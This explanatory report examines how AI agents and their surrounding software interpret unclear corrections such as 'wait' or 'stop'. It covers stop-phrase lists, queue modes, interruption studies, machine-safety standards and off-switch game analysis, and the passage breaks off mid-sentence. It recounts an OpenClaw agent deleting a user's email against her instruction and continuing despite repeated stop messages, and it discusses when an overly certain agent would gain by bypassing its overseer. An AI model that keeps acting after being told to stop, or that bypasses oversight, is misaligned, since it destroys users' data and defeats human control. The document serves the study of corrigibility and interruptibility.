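# How AI agents should interpret unclear corrections from the people who oversee them

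## What overseers signal and why it is ambiguous

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email, is a tool call. A turn is the series of tool calls an agent makes after a person gives it a task, until it finishes, it has a question, or the person interrupts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds around the start of 2026, and one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

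The overseer is the person with authority to correct the agent while it works, usually the user. A correction signal is anything the overseer does that may be an attempt to change what the agent is doing, such as pressing a stop key, typing "no, the other one" or sighing into a microphone. A signal that arrives while the agent is still working is an interruption. The agent, or the software around it, must decide whether the overseer meant the signal as a correction, what change they wanted and how broadly it applies. It can wrongly halt work the overseer wanted to continue, which is a false stop, or continue work the overseer wanted to halt, which is a missed stop.

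Engineers and theorists have proposed roughly four ways for an agent to handle an unclear correction: carry out fixed commands, treat the signal as evidence of what the overseer wants, read it as a message from someone with an intention, or pause and ask. An older worry is whether a machine would accept correction at all. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its overseer without resisting or manipulating them. They have studied this disposition in the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model in which a robot chooses whether to leave a human able to switch it off. But a corrigible agent can still get a correction wrong, for example by taking "stop" to mean something the overseer didn't intend.

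### The channel fixes part of the meaning

A signal reaches the agent, or the software that runs it, through a correction channel such as a stop key, a chat message or a voice line. The channel often determines part of the signal's meaning before any model processes it, and this meaning varies between products. For its Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, GitHub describes Escape as the key for gradual, targeted intervention and Ctrl+C as a hard stop. Pressing Escape at a permission dialog denies that one request, and the agent continues without the tool. Ctrl+C cancels the whole operation, but GitHub notes that a file write already in progress will still complete. If the overseer has queued further prompts, each press of Ctrl+C removes one of them, and the key affects the running work only once the queue is empty.

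According to Anthropic's help pages, pressing Escape in Claude Code interrupts the model mid-response. xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts* describes a setting under which Escape never cancels the turn and only shows a hint to press Ctrl+C. Someone who switches between these products may press Escape out of habit where it has a different effect.

The timing of typed messages varies just as much. GitHub's developer kit has a "steering" mode that puts a message into the agent's current turn. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* explains that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, holds queued messages until the turn ends, while a separate key combination sends a message immediately. The delay hardly matters in a 45-second turn, but a "wait" queued during a 45-minute turn may arrive after the damage is done. In one incident, an agent built on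 the open-source program OpenClaw kept deleting a user's email while she typed messages telling it to stop.

### Six questions about one word

Suppose an agent is tidying a folder that a small team shares. It has moved old drafts into an archive and renamed some files to a common pattern, and it is now working down a list of duplicates, deleting one copy of each. The overseer, who has been half watching, types "wait". That leaves six things open:

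1. Did she mean it for the agent?
2. Does it ask for a stop, a pause, an undo or a redirect?
3. Which action does it concern?
4. How long does it hold?
5. How strongly does she mean it?
6. Did someone with authority send it?

The overseer may not have meant the message for the agent. She may have been in the wrong window, or answering a colleague in a channel the agent can also access. GitHub avoids this question with a rule that anything the user enters while Copilot is working counts as steering for the current task. That default is sensible for a terminal with one person at it, but it would work badly on a voice line in an office.

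If she did mean the agent, "wait" still has several readings. It could mean stop, which ends the work, pause, which halts it so that it can resume, or redirect, which continues it differently. "Wait" usually suggests a pause, but people also say "wait, not the invoices" to redirect, and "wait, where did the March folder go?" when they may be about to ask for an undo. Halting doesn't restore deleted files, which is presumably why Copilot CLI and Claude Code both put undo on a separate control, a double press of Escape. Undo is ambiguous too, since the rewind menu that Anthropic documents can restore the code, the conversation, or both. In the shared folder, the difference would matter a lot to the overseer, because restoring only the conversation would leave the files deleted and remove the agent's record of having deleted them.

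By the time an overseer finishes typing a correction, the agent may have deleted four more files. She could be reacting to the deletion on her screen, to a renaming from a minute ago that she has only just noticed, or to the agent's announcement of its next step. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions, contains about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or nearly nine actions per prompt, so there is usually more than one action a correction could refer to. A correction also means little without the action it answers. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) ran into this problem in *SWE-WhatIf* when they tried to replay recorded sessions with new agents. If the original user objected to a premature commit (saving a code change to the project's history) and the new agent has not committed anything, the recorded objection no longer fits. They had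 to model the reason behind each message to work out what the user would have typed instead.

The scope of a correction is the set of actions it covers and how long it lasts. If an overseer says "Wait" to an agent that is deleting files, she may mean only one file, for the ten seconds it takes her to open it. She may mean all deletions until she tells the agent to go on, or she may be starting a standing rule that nobody deletes anything in that folder without asking. On long jobs, instructions can also be lost when the software summarizes the agent's working record to shorten it, a step known as context compaction. A rule she gave at ten o'clock may be missing from the record by noon, though she never withdrew it.

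Text barely shows how strongly she means it. The same four-letter word can mean "hang on, I had a thought" or express horror. A human assistant across a desk could also see her face and hear her voice. These are implicit signals, behaviour that may reveal disapproval without stating it, and silence is another. An agent makes a false stop if it abandons the whole job over a passing thought, and a missed stop if it finishes its list of duplicates because the message looked mild. In this folder, a missed stop is the worse mistake.

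Finally, the folder belongs to a team, so the person typing may be a colleague who has just seen her own files disappear. She has a claim on the files but no authority over the agent. The word "wait" may also come from a document the agent opened as it worked, rather than from a person typing. A message's position in the record doesn't prove who wrote it, either. When Baumann and colleagues prepared user prompts for a topic analysis, they first had to remove notices that the user had interrupted and messages that software had injected in the user's place.

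The answers depend on one another. If a colleague typed the word about her own files, it probably applies only to those files, but if the overseer typed it in alarm, it probably also applies to whatever the agent did before she looked up.

### What interruptions turn out to mean

Usage records show that people interrupt agents for different reasons. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without step-by-step approval more often, with the share of sessions rising from roughly 20% among newer users to over 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, so that they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it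 needs redirecting. It also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action.

Anthropic then had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions, each with the surrounding session, and group the reasons for them. Researchers merged and renamed some of the groups by hand. The right-hand column below is an inference about what each reason would call for and is not part of Anthropic's results.

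| Why the user interrupted | Share | What the user probably wants next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | A redirect |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | A stop, or a smaller version of the job |
| The user had enough help to proceed alone | 7% | A stop, with nothing to put right |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | A pause while the user works |
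| The user changed the requirements | 5% | A redirect, though the earlier work followed the request |

The listed reasons add up to 68%, and Anthropic did not publish the groups that make up the rest. By these labels, at least 19% of interruptions (the last three rows) did not follow a mistake by the agent. Another 17% were complaints about pace or excess, which may not have concerned the direction of the work. An agent that took every press of Escape to mean "you are doing the wrong thing" would often be wrong.

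The labels deserve some caution because Claude assigned them and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions by hand. The data also cover only one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where they can run the result to see whether it works.

SWE-chat allows a partial outside check on Anthropic's figures, because Baumann and colleagues at Stanford published the underlying sessions. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, which the researchers analysed separately for this comparison, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. The two sources differ on how often the agent stops to ask, and neither separates useful questions from needless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users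 interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found clarifying questions in only about 3% of turns.

Users mostly correct an agent after it has finished a turn. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted. The researchers sorted this pushback into three classes. A correction gives the agent information it can use ("you changed the wrong file"). A rejection refuses or reverses the work without offering a fix ("undo that"). A failure report states that the result does not work ("same error, try again"). The correction class also includes users changing their minds ("on second thought, skip the tests"), so a "correction" in these data may follow work that matched the request exactly.

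The words of a correction may carry little of its meaning. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. All the new information came from the interruption and its timing, which showed that the request did not mean whatever the agent had just begun.

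Sometimes a correction is about an action the agent has not taken yet. In Claude Code, one tool call marks the switch from planning to execution. It makes up 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. In that case, an agent that responded by searching its finished work for an error would miss what the user wanted changed.

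The labelling exercise gives a rough measure of how hard these signals are to classify. Two of the researchers, who could see the conversation, chose among three kinds of pushback and "no pushback", and gave the same label to 80 of 90 prompts. The language model that labelled the full dataset, a small one chosen partly for its cost, matched the agreed human labels on 67 of 100 prompts, and on 79 when the only question was whether a prompt was pushback. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, matched 74 and 83. The figure of 45.7% therefore has a wide margin of error, and the researchers warn against taking such labels at face value.

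The SWE-chat sample is also limited to developers who chose to install a logging tool and who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. The tool never uploads sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent produced, so the sample probably misses some of the bluntest stops.

Developers give somewhat different reasons when asked directly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. These percentages count people who recognised a reason, not interruptions, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's shares.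 The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and they may remember stopping an agent from wiping a directory better than the many times they interrupted one out of impatience.

### Stepping in on web agents

The evidence so far concerns programmers. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied people using a web browser agent to shop, search and book. Twenty participants each did 20 tasks, half standard and half of their own choosing, producing 400 recorded runs. The agent highlighted each click or entry before making it, and the participant could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

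Participants stepped in to fix mistakes and break the agent out of loops. They also stepped in over preferences they had never stated. Some had asked the agent to buy toothpaste and realised they cared about the brand only when they saw what it was choosing. They also helped when the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out, for example because of a captcha or an awkward drop-down menu. Changing the plan would be the wrong response to that kind of help.

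People also differed in what they did after taking control. The researchers grouped participants by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they handed control back. "Collaborative" users made short, early interventions and returned control. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the job themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often, and "hands-off" users hardly at all. If the grouping holds up, the same press of the pause button means "one fix, then carry on" from one person and "I'll take it from here" from another. However, the study had only 20 participants, all aged between 20 and 30, so it is weak evidence that these four groups apply to people in general.

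Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene. They report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over untrained versions of the same models, which scored 23.9% and 18.3%. The best trained model scored 85.3%, but a rule that never predicts an intervention scores the same, because people let most steps pass. The paper's percentages imply that 37 of the 251 test steps were interventions, and that this model caught 8 of them and raised 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training but was given two worked examples and allowed to reason, caught 21 and raised 74 false alarms. These are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but the screen and the history of the task gave them only a weak indication of when a person would step in, and they did not have to predict why.

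The researchers built their predictor into a working agent that asked for input only when it expected an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier agent, so the ratings being compared come mostly from different people.

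## Treating a stop signal as a fixed command

One way to handle an unclear signal is to not let the agent interpret it. Developers decide in advance what a stop signal means, and ordinary software outside the model carries it out. When the overseer presses the stop key or sends the agreed word, the software ends the run, regardless of what the model is doing or whether it agrees.

### Why a stop should bypass the model

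People often stop an agent because it has misread its task, lost an instruction or obeyed text that someone planted in a web page. In those cases the agent's judgement has failed, and a stop that relies on the same judgement can fail for the same reason. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its user wants an empty inbox might take "do not do that" to mean one email and carry on with the rest. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure and usually guard against it by building the safeguard from separate parts.

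A fixed meaning is also easier to test. A developer can send "stop" to the software before every release and check that the run ends. If a model interprets the word, the result may depend on everything else in the agent's record, and the developer can test only a few of the possible cases. A fixed meaning also lets the overseer learn once what the command does and rely on it under pressure. It is faster too, because software can compare a short message with a list while the model is busy, whereas a model usually has to finish its current step before it reads anything new.

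The view that a stop signal is a fixed command is most convincing when it covers only halting. A fixed command can't express a correction such as "use the other folder", but supporters of the view need only hold that someone who wants the work to end shouldn't have to persuade the agent first. Safe interruptibility is a separate problem, which concerns whether repeated interruptions change what a learning agent tries to do.

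### How machine safety separates intentions

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has braked to a standstill, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a standstill but leaves the power on, so the machine can hold its position and resume later.

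Cutting the power immediately isn't always the safest choice. A heavy grinding wheel can coast for minutes without power, so using the motor as a brake may stop it sooner. The standard therefore allows either category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, depending on the machine's hazards. It doesn't allow category 2, which leaves the machine powered and able to move again.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, also requires that one action by one person be enough to trigger the stop. The stop overrides the machine's other functions and stays in force until someone resets the control by hand. Resetting must not restart the machine, only allow a person to restart it with a separate start command.

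Under these rules the machine never has to guess what the worker meant, because the worker indicates it by choosing a control. In the shared folder case, separate controls for stop, pause and undo would make clear what kind of halt the overseer wanted when she said "wait", but not which files she was worried about.

The stop categories have rough equivalents in software. Killing an agent's process resembles a category 0 stop because it takes effect at once, though it may leave a file half written. Letting the current write finish before ending the run is closer to category 1, and Copilot CLI's hard stop works roughly this way. A pause that keeps the session ready to resume resembles category 2. The comparison fails when an agent's effects reach beyond its own computer. A machine at rest without power can do little further harm, but a job an agent started on a remote server may continue after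 the agent's process ends.

The reset rule from machine safety applies more directly to agents. If the overseer stops a deletion and then asks "what did you delete?", her question shouldn't restart the deletion. The rule also applies to recovery after a crash. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), eligible interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but under the reset rule, a task that a person deliberately stopped should never be eligible.

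Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. This includes being able to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (paragraph 4(e)). Like the choice between categories 0 and 1, that phrase implies that the fastest halt may not be the right one. But the Act doesn't define a safe state for a software agent or require the stop to bypass the model.

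The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, so it would not normally cover an agent tidying its user's own inbox. It also does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

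Interruptibility is also one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents in the consensus from an international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The consensus lists human oversight separately, which makes sense because a person can watch an agent closely and still have no reliable way to halt it. Summer Yue of Meta, one of the contributors, had been in that position three months earlier.

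### The OpenClaw incident

OpenClaw runs an AI agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2026 Yue, who directed AI alignment work at Meta, was running it on a Mac mini. ForkLog reported that she had tried the agent elsewhere first and had come to trust it enough to give it access to her real inbox.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) republished Yue's account on 23 February, with a description of her screenshot. Yue had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and the shortened record no longer contained her instruction. The agent then began deleting email.

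At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands and made comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she terminated the agent there.

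Accounts of the damage differ. The database entry describes an attempt to delete emails. The OECD's summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, which it labels as AI-generated, reports that hundreds were deleted, and TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number above 200. Yue's post described the agent deleting her inbox at speed, so the database entry probably understates what happened. However, she may have been able to recover the emails, because the agent's comments refer to trashing mail and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

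TechBriefly reported that the agent afterwards acknowledged violating her instructions and wrote a new rule into its memory barring bulk email operations without explicit approval. This would not reassure a supporter of fixed commands, because the new rule, like the lost instruction, is text that the model has to read and follow. The surrounding software could instead enforce the requirement by blocking every deletion until the user approves it, and compaction could not remove that block.

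OpenClaw already had a fixed stop command. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made within days of the incident, shows the abort list as it had stood until then:

- stop
- esc
- abort
- wait
- exit
- interrupt

The software compared the user's whole message with this list, ignoring capitalization and any spaces at the beginning or end. A message containing only one listed word would end the run, as would the command /stop or a click on the Stop button in OpenClaw's web interface.

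Two of Yue's messages contained the word "stop", but neither matched because both included other words. "STOP OPENCLAW", for example, failed because it included the program's name. The old comparison also didn't remove punctuation, so even "stop!" would not have matched. This explanation assumes that her copy of OpenClaw used the list as it stood just before the fix, which seems likely, though her account doesn't establish it.

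The first fix lengthened the list from 6 entries to 20 and made the software ignore punctuation at the end of a message. Two of the new entries match Yue's later messages word for word, so her experience almost certainly prompted the change. However, a test in the same change required that her earlier message, "do not do that", not count as an abort.

The developers may have had a sensible reason for that test. Suppose an agent working through a list of errands says it will also email the landlord, and the user replies "do not do that". She may want it to skip the email and finish the other errands. But Yue used the same words to try to stop everything. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 reversed the decision and made the exact phrase a stop trigger. It also added stop words in at least nine other languages.

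The table applies each version of the list to the messages in Yue's screenshot.

| Yue's message | Original list | First fix | Version 2026.2.24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6:00 "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No abort | No abort | No abort |
| 6:01 "Do not do that" | No abort | No abort | Abort |
| 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" | No abort | Abort | Abort |
| 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW" | No abort | Abort | Abort |

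The first fix would have ended the run at 6:02, and the release would have ended it a minute earlier. Both results depend on matching words that the developers had already seen her use, so they provide little evidence of how well the list would work for the next person.

Fixed commands can also cause false stops. On the February list, "wait" had the same effect as "stop". It aborted the whole run, cleared any follow-up messages in the queue and stopped any sub-agents the run had started. An overseer who typed "wait" to get ten seconds to look at a file would have ended the job. A user who answered a question about a terminal program with just "exit" could have stopped the agent by accident.

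OpenClaw's developers seem to have reconsidered treating "wait" as a stop command. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, as it stood in October 2026, lists "halt" as a stop phrase but not "wait". If that list is complete, typing "wait" now sends the agent an ordinary message and doesn't stop anything. That suits people who want a pause, but it could surprise anyone who learned in February that "wait" was a stop command.

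### When an ordinary message reaches the agent

A message that matches nothing on the abort list still has to reach the model, and the software decides when. OpenClaw calls the rule for this a queue mode. The July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four modes for messages that arrive during a run:

- **Steer** puts the message into the current run at the next opportunity.
- **Followup** holds the message until the run ends and then gives it a turn of its own.
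- **Collect** also waits for the run to end, but combines compatible waiting messages into one turn.
- **Interrupt** aborts the current run and starts a new one with the newest message.

Even in steer mode, the "next opportunity" may not be soon. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the software finishes the model's whole batch of tool calls before it adds the waiting messages to the record and calls the model again. If a batch contains five deletions and the user objects during the second, the other three will still go ahead before the model receives her objection.

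A single tool call can also do a lot of damage. Yue's agent had written a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old, which suggests that one command may have cleared many emails. If so, a steering message would not have reached the agent until the loop finished, and only an abort could have stopped it sooner.

In January 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a steering message cancelled any tool calls still pending when the software reached the next gap between calls. By July, the software completed the batch before acting on the message. OpenClaw explains that this keeps the results of tool calls together with the request that produced them. It also means that a correction takes longer to take effect.

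The software may also hold messages until no new ones have arrived for a short time, so that a burst arrives as one message. This wait was 1,000 milliseconds in January and 500 by July. It applies mainly to messages that are waiting for a run to end. OpenClaw's own steering doesn't use it, but the wait does apply to steering when OpenClaw runs its agent through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Half a second matters little compared with the time a long run takes to finish.

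The choice of mode has a much larger effect, and the default has changed since Yue's incident. In January the default was collect, so ordinary messages waited until the agent had finished. Version 2026.4.29, which OpenClaw (2026) released at the end of April, made steer the default. OpenClaw's reason, given in the May edition of its *Command queue*, is that steering keeps the active turn responsive without starting a second run. A later version, 2026.9.2, lets people with certain OpenAI connections correct GPT-6 Astra before it finishes its response.

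The old default may explain what happened to Yue, though this is an inference, since none of the accounts mentions her queue setting. If the default was still "collect" in late February and she hadn't changed it, the software would have held her messages in a queue while the agent went on deleting. The model wouldn't have seen "Do not do that" until the run was over. It is also possible that the model received the messages and carried on anyway. The quiet window can't be the explanation, because she sent her messages about a minute apart.

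The agent's later apology doesn't settle the question. The agent may have read the messages only after the run ended, but it could equally have apologized because Yue asked about the deletions after she restarted it.

Whether the messages reached the model matters for the choice between approaches. If they didn't, the model did not ignore its user, although several headlines and summaries described it that way, and even a model that understood human intentions perfectly would have kept deleting. The remedy would then lie in the software that carries the message, which is where supporters of fixed commands want the stop to be. If the messages did arrive, the incident supports them in a different way, because the model's judgement failed and it then failed to recognise the stop.

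Interrupt mode would have done better under either explanation. The software would have aborted the run at 6:00, when Yue asked what was going on, without needing to recognise her question as an objection. But it would also end a run whenever a user asked how the work was going or added a detail. It then immediately starts a new run with the newest message as its prompt. In machine-safety terms, the stop and the restart share one control, so safety depends on how the model responds to the message.

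### Phrase lists and stop buttons

No list of stop phrases can be complete. OpenClaw's current FAQ gives 20 English phrases, but they do not include "stop it", "stop now", "cancel" or "please do not do that". The FAQ also names eight other languages whose common stop words will work, but Korean and Turkish are not among them. Developers can add a phrase after each incident, but the next frightened user will probably choose different words.

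They could instead look for stop words anywhere in a message, which would catch many phrases that a whole-message comparison would miss. The source code of aidaemon, another agent program, includes a function that searches for a cancel keyword and checks that no negation comes before it, so that "do not stop" doesn't stop the agent. However, "stop emailing Dana and finish the report" passes the negation check even though it redirects the agent to other work. Each such case needs another rule, and the software ends up interpreting language far more crudely than the model it was supposed to bypass.

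A stop control doesn't need a list of stop words. A button or a reserved command such as /stop works whatever language the user writes in and however upset she is. Replit's coding agent separates stopping from ordinary instructions in this way. According to Replit's *Message Queue*, typed messages wait their turn, while a Pause button stops the agent's current work and lets the user send a message ahead of the queue.

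A dedicated control can also clear queued messages, which a stop phrase in an ordinary message can't do unless the software recognises it. When someone stops a whole session, OpenClaw first cancels the waiting messages that the person has authority over and then aborts the active runs. This order prevents queued messages from starting new work before the session has fully stopped. Copilot CLI, by contrast, makes the user clear the queue one key press at a time. OpenClaw's authority check also limits who may stop the agent, whereas anyone nearby can press the emergency button in a factory. A colleague who sees her files disappearing from the shared folder might reasonably prefer the factory's rule.

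A stop button is only as reliable as the software behind it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examines the approval gates, cancellation commands and time limits in the frameworks that developers use to build agents. The names and documentation of these controls imply that no action they govern will go ahead while a run is paused or cancelled. The subtitle refers to an "enforcement gap" between what the controls imply and what they enforce.

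Before OpenClaw version 2026.4.29, a request to abort a session could return while the run was still shutting down, so other software might treat the session as stopped before it had halted. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, users should end a background process that the agent started by asking the agent to run a kill command, so the stop still depends on the agent's judgement.

A Cursor user described a similar failure in the forum thread *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*. The agent was trying to repair a program and ignored typed requests to stop. The user then pressed the stop and cancel buttons, but the agent's restarts continued in the terminal. This single, unconfirmed bug report doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a stop control has to halt both the model and everything the agent has started.

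The software can also mistake a dropped connection for a press of the stop button. In many web applications, both close the connection between the browser and the server. TanStack's *AbortInfo*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building such applications, warns developers not to infer intent from an abort alone. The toolkit provides a separate marker that is true only when someone has explicitly asked to cancel. Without it, a server might abandon an hour's work because the user lost their network connection.

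Developers can find and fix these engineering faults by testing, but it is harder to make sure that people use the right control in an emergency. Judging by the code and documentation of the time, sending only "stop" or /stop from her phone would probably have ended Yue's run. She works on AI alignment and had used the program before, but she still typed full phrases. When users on X asked whether she had made a mistake, she called it a "rookie mistake", but many people would write to a chat assistant as they would to a person.

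Machine designers put a large red stop button within reach so that workers don't have to remember a command. Developers have less freedom to add such a button for an agent that people control through WhatsApp, because another company designs the screen, so a list of stop phrases remains useful there as a backup. When it is unclear whether a phrase means stop, how readily the agent should halt depends on how the harm from a false stop compares with the harm from a missed one.

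Even with a dependable stop button, an agent would have to interpret most corrections, because people who interrupt an agent often want to redirect it. If a user presses stop because the agent is editing the wrong file, the agent halts but still has to work out which file she wanted.

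## Treating a correction as evidence of what the overseer wants

An agent that obeys stop commands without learning from them may repeat its mistake. Suppose the overseer of the shared folder presses stop as the agent deletes a spreadsheet, looks at the file, and then tells the agent to carry on. If the stop command changed only the agent's next step, the agent may delete a similar spreadsheet a minute later, and she will have to stop it again.

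Many researchers in robotics and AI theory think the agent should learn from the first press. They reason that the overseer knows things about the goal that the agent doesn't, so a correction should change the agent's beliefs about what she wants as well as its next step. She may know that a colleague is still editing the spreadsheet, or she may have preferences that she couldn't have written down in advance, as some of the web shoppers did about toothpaste.

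These researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, which scores each possible course of action by how good it is for that person. The agent doesn't know the right reward function, so it starts with a range of candidates, and each correction makes some more probable and others less probable.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might have. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's payoff, so the two never have opposed interests. The game has two moves:

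1. The robot can act at once (payoff U), switch itself off (payoff 0), or announce the action and wait.
2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead (payoff U) or presses the off switch (payoff 0).

Acting at once covers any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If it doesn't wait, it has to choose before learning anything about U, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The advantage of waiting is the difference:

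Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The advantage can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The advantage is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the agent in the shared folder is about to delete a batch of files. There is a 0.7 probability that they are true duplicates, in which case the deletion is worth +10 to the overseer. There is a 0.3 probability that some of them contain a colleague's edits, in which case it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so an agent working alone should go ahead. Waiting for the overseer is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she allows the good deletion and stops the bad one. The gain of 6 is the expected loss she prevents.

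If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time in either case, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, which is still much better than the 1 from acting at once. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which falls to 1 when e is 6/13, or about 46%.

The same numbers show how much the agent should learn from being stopped. Before the overseer responds, the agent gives the deletion a 70% chance of being good.

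| How often she errs | Value of waiting | Chance the deletion is good, given a stop | Value of going ahead after a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 7.0 | 0% | −20.0 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 37% | −8.9 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 61% | −1.7 |
| 46% | 1.0 | 67% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 70% | +1.0 |

If an overseer who errs 20% of the time stops an agent from deleting a batch of files, the agent should expect the deletion to do harm, and it should be warier of the next batch if the files look similar. If she errs 50% of the time, her stop is no better than a coin toss, so the agent learns nothing from it.

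The table also shows why the break-even error rate is 46%. Above that rate, an agent that only calculated expected value would still expect to do good by going ahead after she had told it to stop, so it would gain nothing by waiting for her. The agent also has to estimate her error rate, and its estimate may be wrong. A supporter of fixed commands would point out that a stop key doesn't depend on that estimate.

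People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, since a disastrous deletion is easier to recognise than a slightly unhelpful one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model an overseer who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/n)), where n measures how noisy her choices are. With n set to 10, she would wrongly stop the good deletion 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting would again be worth about 4.4.

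For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they derive a general formula:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² measures its uncertainty. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The term |μ| × P(C) is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value to her, so σ² × E[π′(U)] is what the robot gains because her choices depend on U.

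As an agent's uncertainty shrinks towards zero, so does the benefit of waiting for its overseer, leaving only the loss from her mistakes. An agent certain that the deletion was worth +10 would expect 8 from waiting for an overseer who errs 20% of the time and 10 from acting at once, so it would have a reason to bypass her. This is the argument's central weakness as a safety measure, because an agent can be certain and wrong.

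*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) develops this worry for agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in an override. For almost any goal, such an agent does better, other things being equal, if people are less likely to overrule it. But Clark accepts that an agent which is uncertain of its goal prefers to defer, under the conditions of the off-switch game. One of those conditions is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows that without this condition, even a robot with a perfectly rational human may do better by sometimes not deferring.

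Developers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful. The loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for software agents, since they usually have many.

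The game also leaves out most of what makes a correction unclear. It has only one action, so the human can't be objecting to a different one, and she can only allow or stop that action, not ask for a smaller change.

### What the overseer could have done instead

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the reasoning to signals other than an off switch. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, most of which nobody states aloud. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, and the robot can learn from the fact that she didn't. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is:

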